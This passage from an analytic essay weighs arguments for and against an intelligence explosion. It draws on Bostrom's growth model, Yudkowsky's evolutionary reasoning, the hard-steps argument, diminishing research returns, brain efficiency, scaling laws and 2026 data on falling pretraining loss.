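The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for this, which Thorstad discusses. The rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (the amount and quality of effort spent on improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the effort that each unit of improvement takes). Suppose that a mind of ability *I* supplies effort in proportion to *I*^*p*, and that the difficulty of the next improvement rises as *I*^*d*. Then

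rate of improvement = *k* × *I*^(*p* − *d*)

where *k* is a constant. If natural selection supplied constant effort, *p* was zero. If it also produced steady gains, *d* was zero too, and ability rose in a straight line. A machine that does its own research has a *p* above zero. With *p* at 1 and *d* still at zero, its ability grows exponentially.

In this model, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1 − *p* + *d*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

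| *p* − *d* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years to reach about 1,000 times the ability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times | 350,000 |
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 75 |
| 1 | the same | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times | 3.3 |
| 2 | half | 2 |

Any value above zero makes the yearly gain grow, so steady returns plus reinvestment produce some acceleration. But with a value of 0.5, ability grows by a smaller percentage each year. Thorstad notes that most people who expect an intelligence explosion mean growth that is faster than exponential, which requires a value above 1.

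Yudkowsky's example of such growth is a version of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. (If the engineers speed up continuously instead of at each doubling, it takes 26 months.) He offers this only as a reason to expect much faster research, not as a forecast. Real growth of this kind always runs into a limit. Thorstad mentions a model from 1960 in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

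The hominin record bears only on *d*. Even if hominin ability rose in a straight line under constant selection, we wouldn't know how much better a more intelligent mind is at improving minds. Selection for larger brains probably strengthened, so ability could also have risen in a straight line with *d* above zero. The value of *d* also depends on the scale used to measure ability, and nobody has a scale for comparing ability across species.

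Chalmers tried to support a high *p* by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could invent a computer from someone who could invent nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was yet unable to design computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence brings a proportional gain in design ability.

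### Is engineering easier than evolution?

Yudkowsky's inference from the fossil record to machines relies on his argument that a step should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. Engineers can imagine a whole design and correct its faults before building it, while every intermediate form in evolution has to be useful. This is why animals almost never have freely rotating wheels, although wheels are efficient and people make them easily.

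He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years for the first step and less than two million for the second. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he regards human intelligence as a small addition to a brain that had mostly evolved already.

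Yudkowsky acknowledges that an upper limit on difficulty doesn't determine how hard each step is. The early steps could be far easier for engineers than for evolution and the last one only slightly easier. He thinks such unevenness is unlikely without specific evidence. He makes an exception for machines that match *Homo erectus* without resembling it, as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. This exception now matters because engineers built today's language models by training them on human writing, not by building an ape's mind and then improving it. The order in which evolution produced abilities is therefore a weak guide to the order in which machines acquire them.

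The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's search. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take about 10^37 operations per second. With other models of the neuron, their estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16, so they concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by searching more cleverly than evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

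Their figures do support Yudkowsky's picture of hominin evolution as the icing. Before farming, fewer than ten million people were alive at a time, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons. Simulating three million years of that population in one year would take at most 3 × 10^27 operations per second, about three billion times less than simulating the whole history of nervous systems in the same time. By this measure, hominin evolution was a tiny part of the search, but it started from an ape's brain, which engineers don't know how to build.

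### Lucky planets and hard steps

There is a more basic problem with inferring from our own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Even if intelligent life appears on only one planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves will live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

Philosophers haven't settled how much evidence our own existence provides about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist, and this almost guarantees that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all observers. Our existence is then no evidence about the difficulty, so we need other evidence.

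Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is one source of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are further examples. Our existence didn't depend on these animals becoming intelligent, so they are evidence that evolution can get that far without extraordinary luck. They don't show that getting from there to human intelligence is easy, since no other living lineage has done it.

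The timing of evolution provides different evidence. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times were 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened faster, but the three hard ones took about equally long, even though one is a hundred times harder than another. If the hardest lock took a million years on average, its time in successful attempts would still be 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

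A lock that is very hard to open within an hour has almost the same small chance of opening in each minute. Making it ten times harder makes success ten times rarer, but the successes are still spread almost evenly across the hour. Hard steps in evolution should likewise be scattered at random through the period in which a planet can support life, however hard each one is.

Earth's habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. The chance that *n* randomly scattered steps all fall in the first four-fifths of the period is 0.8^*n*. For seven steps this is 21%, so the number of hard steps probably wasn't much greater than seven. With seven steps, the chance that a particular one took three million years or less is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky goes slightly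 further and says the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly include a hard step.

His version needs a qualification, because mammals or primates may have waited a very long time for a lucky change that finally happened in a hominin. We could date the change but not the start of the wait, so the step would look quick. The calculation makes it unlikely that a hard step both began and ended within hominin evolution, but it doesn't make it unlikely that a longer wait ended there.

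A step also counts as "hard" here only if it takes longer on average than the whole life of the planet. If each improvement to the hominin brain took ten times as much selection as the last, but all of them still fitted into three million years, none would count as hard. So the timing argument helps to rule out a cosmic fluke, but it barely constrains the value of *d*.

### When ideas become harder to find

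Thorstad bases his case for a high *d* on research done by humans. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going increased eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that this growing difficulty is a property of the problems, so using machines as researchers won't remove it.

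Progress can accelerate even as ideas become steadily harder to find, if the research effort grows fast enough. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow down. But if the researchers were programs whose output doubled whenever the chips did, each doubling would take only 57% as long as the last. Drug research has no such feedback, because new drugs don't speed up chemists' work.

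Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection to this calculation. A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows, and improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power. Suppose that a tenth of the time spent on chip research goes on work that can't be sped up. The first doubling in the researchers' speed then makes progress 82% faster, but the sixth makes it only 12% faster. Since each doubling of the chips is 14% harder than the last, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

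In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky responded to the AI researcher's argument that science already improves itself yet makes only linear progress, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel the feedback. Yudkowsky replied that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy still grows exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy. He also guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster. This works out to a gain of about 48% for each doubling of speed, well above the 14% needed for chips. But a constant gain per doubling assumes that no part of the work has a fixed minimum time, which Thorstad disputes.

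### How much room brains leave for improvement

Cannell questions whether machines have much room to improve on the brain. Yudkowsky has said the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of thermodynamics allow. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that this limit applies only to exotic machines. The brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations per second on about 10 watts. A millionfold gain in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which Cannell considers too little for reliable ordinary, irreversible computing.

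Cannell argues that brains are close to a Pareto frontier, where improving one feature, such as energy use, makes another worse, such as size or speed. Evolution repeatedly produced similar designs over hundreds of millions of years, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too, so Cannell doubts that there is a radically better design for a machine to find.

Even if this is right, an efficient brain could be far less capable than the best mind anyone could build. Hominin brains had to fit into a body and run on food. A data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain, and engineers can copy a trained system instead of training each new one from scratch. But if apes' brains were already near the Pareto frontier, Yudkowsky is probably wrong that better design produced most of the human advantage.

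Cannell also argues that training time would limit how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI that improves its own design has to train the new version, and Cannell estimates that training a system of human ability takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. All the high-end AI chips then in existence could together perform about 10^26 operations a day. If human-level training took 10^26 operations and each new level of ability took ten times as much as the last, a machine using all those chips would need more than a week to get one level above human. Cannell was writing when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and the supply of chips has grown since. But each round of reinvestment still takes time, which the table above leaves out.

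Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much this delay matters. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slow secondary decays. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. A long training run could similarly slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

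Recent measurements suggest that AI software has improved substantially, though not in one leap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest AI companies don't publish their methods, so their figures may differ.

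### Scaling laws and a doubled brain

Researchers can enlarge an artificial neural network while changing almost nothing else, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain. The results follow neural scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, as long as it has enough data and training. If the exponent is -0.1, for example, doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error requires a model about 1,000 times as large. Thorstad counts these laws as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because error falls much more slowly than size grows.

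In *From generative AI to the brain*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2025) applies AI scaling laws to brains. Under the rule he uses, the performance of fully trained models rises in proportion to their size, while the computing needed to train them rises as size squared. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, he reasons, one twice as large would take 60. Networks also tend to improve most towards the end of training, so a person with the larger brain would be behind everyone else for the first 40 or 50 years. Evolution might have stopped enlarging our brains because larger ones would take too long to educate.

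Gros's figure of 60 years is probably too high even on his own assumptions. A brain with twice as many connections also does about twice as much computing each year, so four times the training would take 30 years. The squared rule also fits apes badly. If a human brain needs 15 years, one a quarter of the size should need only 11 months, but Cannell estimates that chimpanzees take about half as long to mature as we do. But Gros is right that a larger brain is of little use without enough time to learn. This may be one reason hominin brains grew slowly. It limits machines less, because a company can train a model once and then copy it.

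By these rules, doubling a network's size could cut its error by 7% while doubling its performance. Comparisons between machines therefore have the same problem of scale as comparisons between apes and humans, even though researchers can measure error precisely. A small fall in error can matter a great deal if it removes the last mistake in a long proof, but hardly at all if the model only gets better at guessing the next word of a stock phrase.

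### Falling loss in 2026

The best public record of such errors at a leading company is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and that model, but what the models could do changed far more than a 23% drop would lead one to expect.

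Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. All the models were tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in computing power should produce ever smaller falls in loss, so an acceleration means that the inputs grew faster, the methods improved, or both.

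One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published numbers are consistent with this. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The fitted line takes more than three years to fall that much, so loss probably changed little for much of the time after GPT-4. A company catching up would show a sharp acceleration even if its returns were diminishing.

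Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a curve for the company's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

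Direct measures of capability also show acceleration, but not in the pattern that compounding would produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no speedup on the fourth, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, looks at the companies separately and finds that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and was fairly steady before and after each change. The data are sparse, but this looks more like two companies adopting the same new method than like a process that keeps speeding itself up.

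These results count against the idea that returns in machines have already collapsed, since loss was falling faster in 2026 than before. But OpenAI's graph plots loss against the date rather than against inputs, much as Yudkowsky plots hominin ability against millions of years. Working out the returns would require knowing the computing power, data and research effort behind each model. Estimating *p* would also require knowing how much of that research the company's own AI did, and how much slower progress would have been without it.
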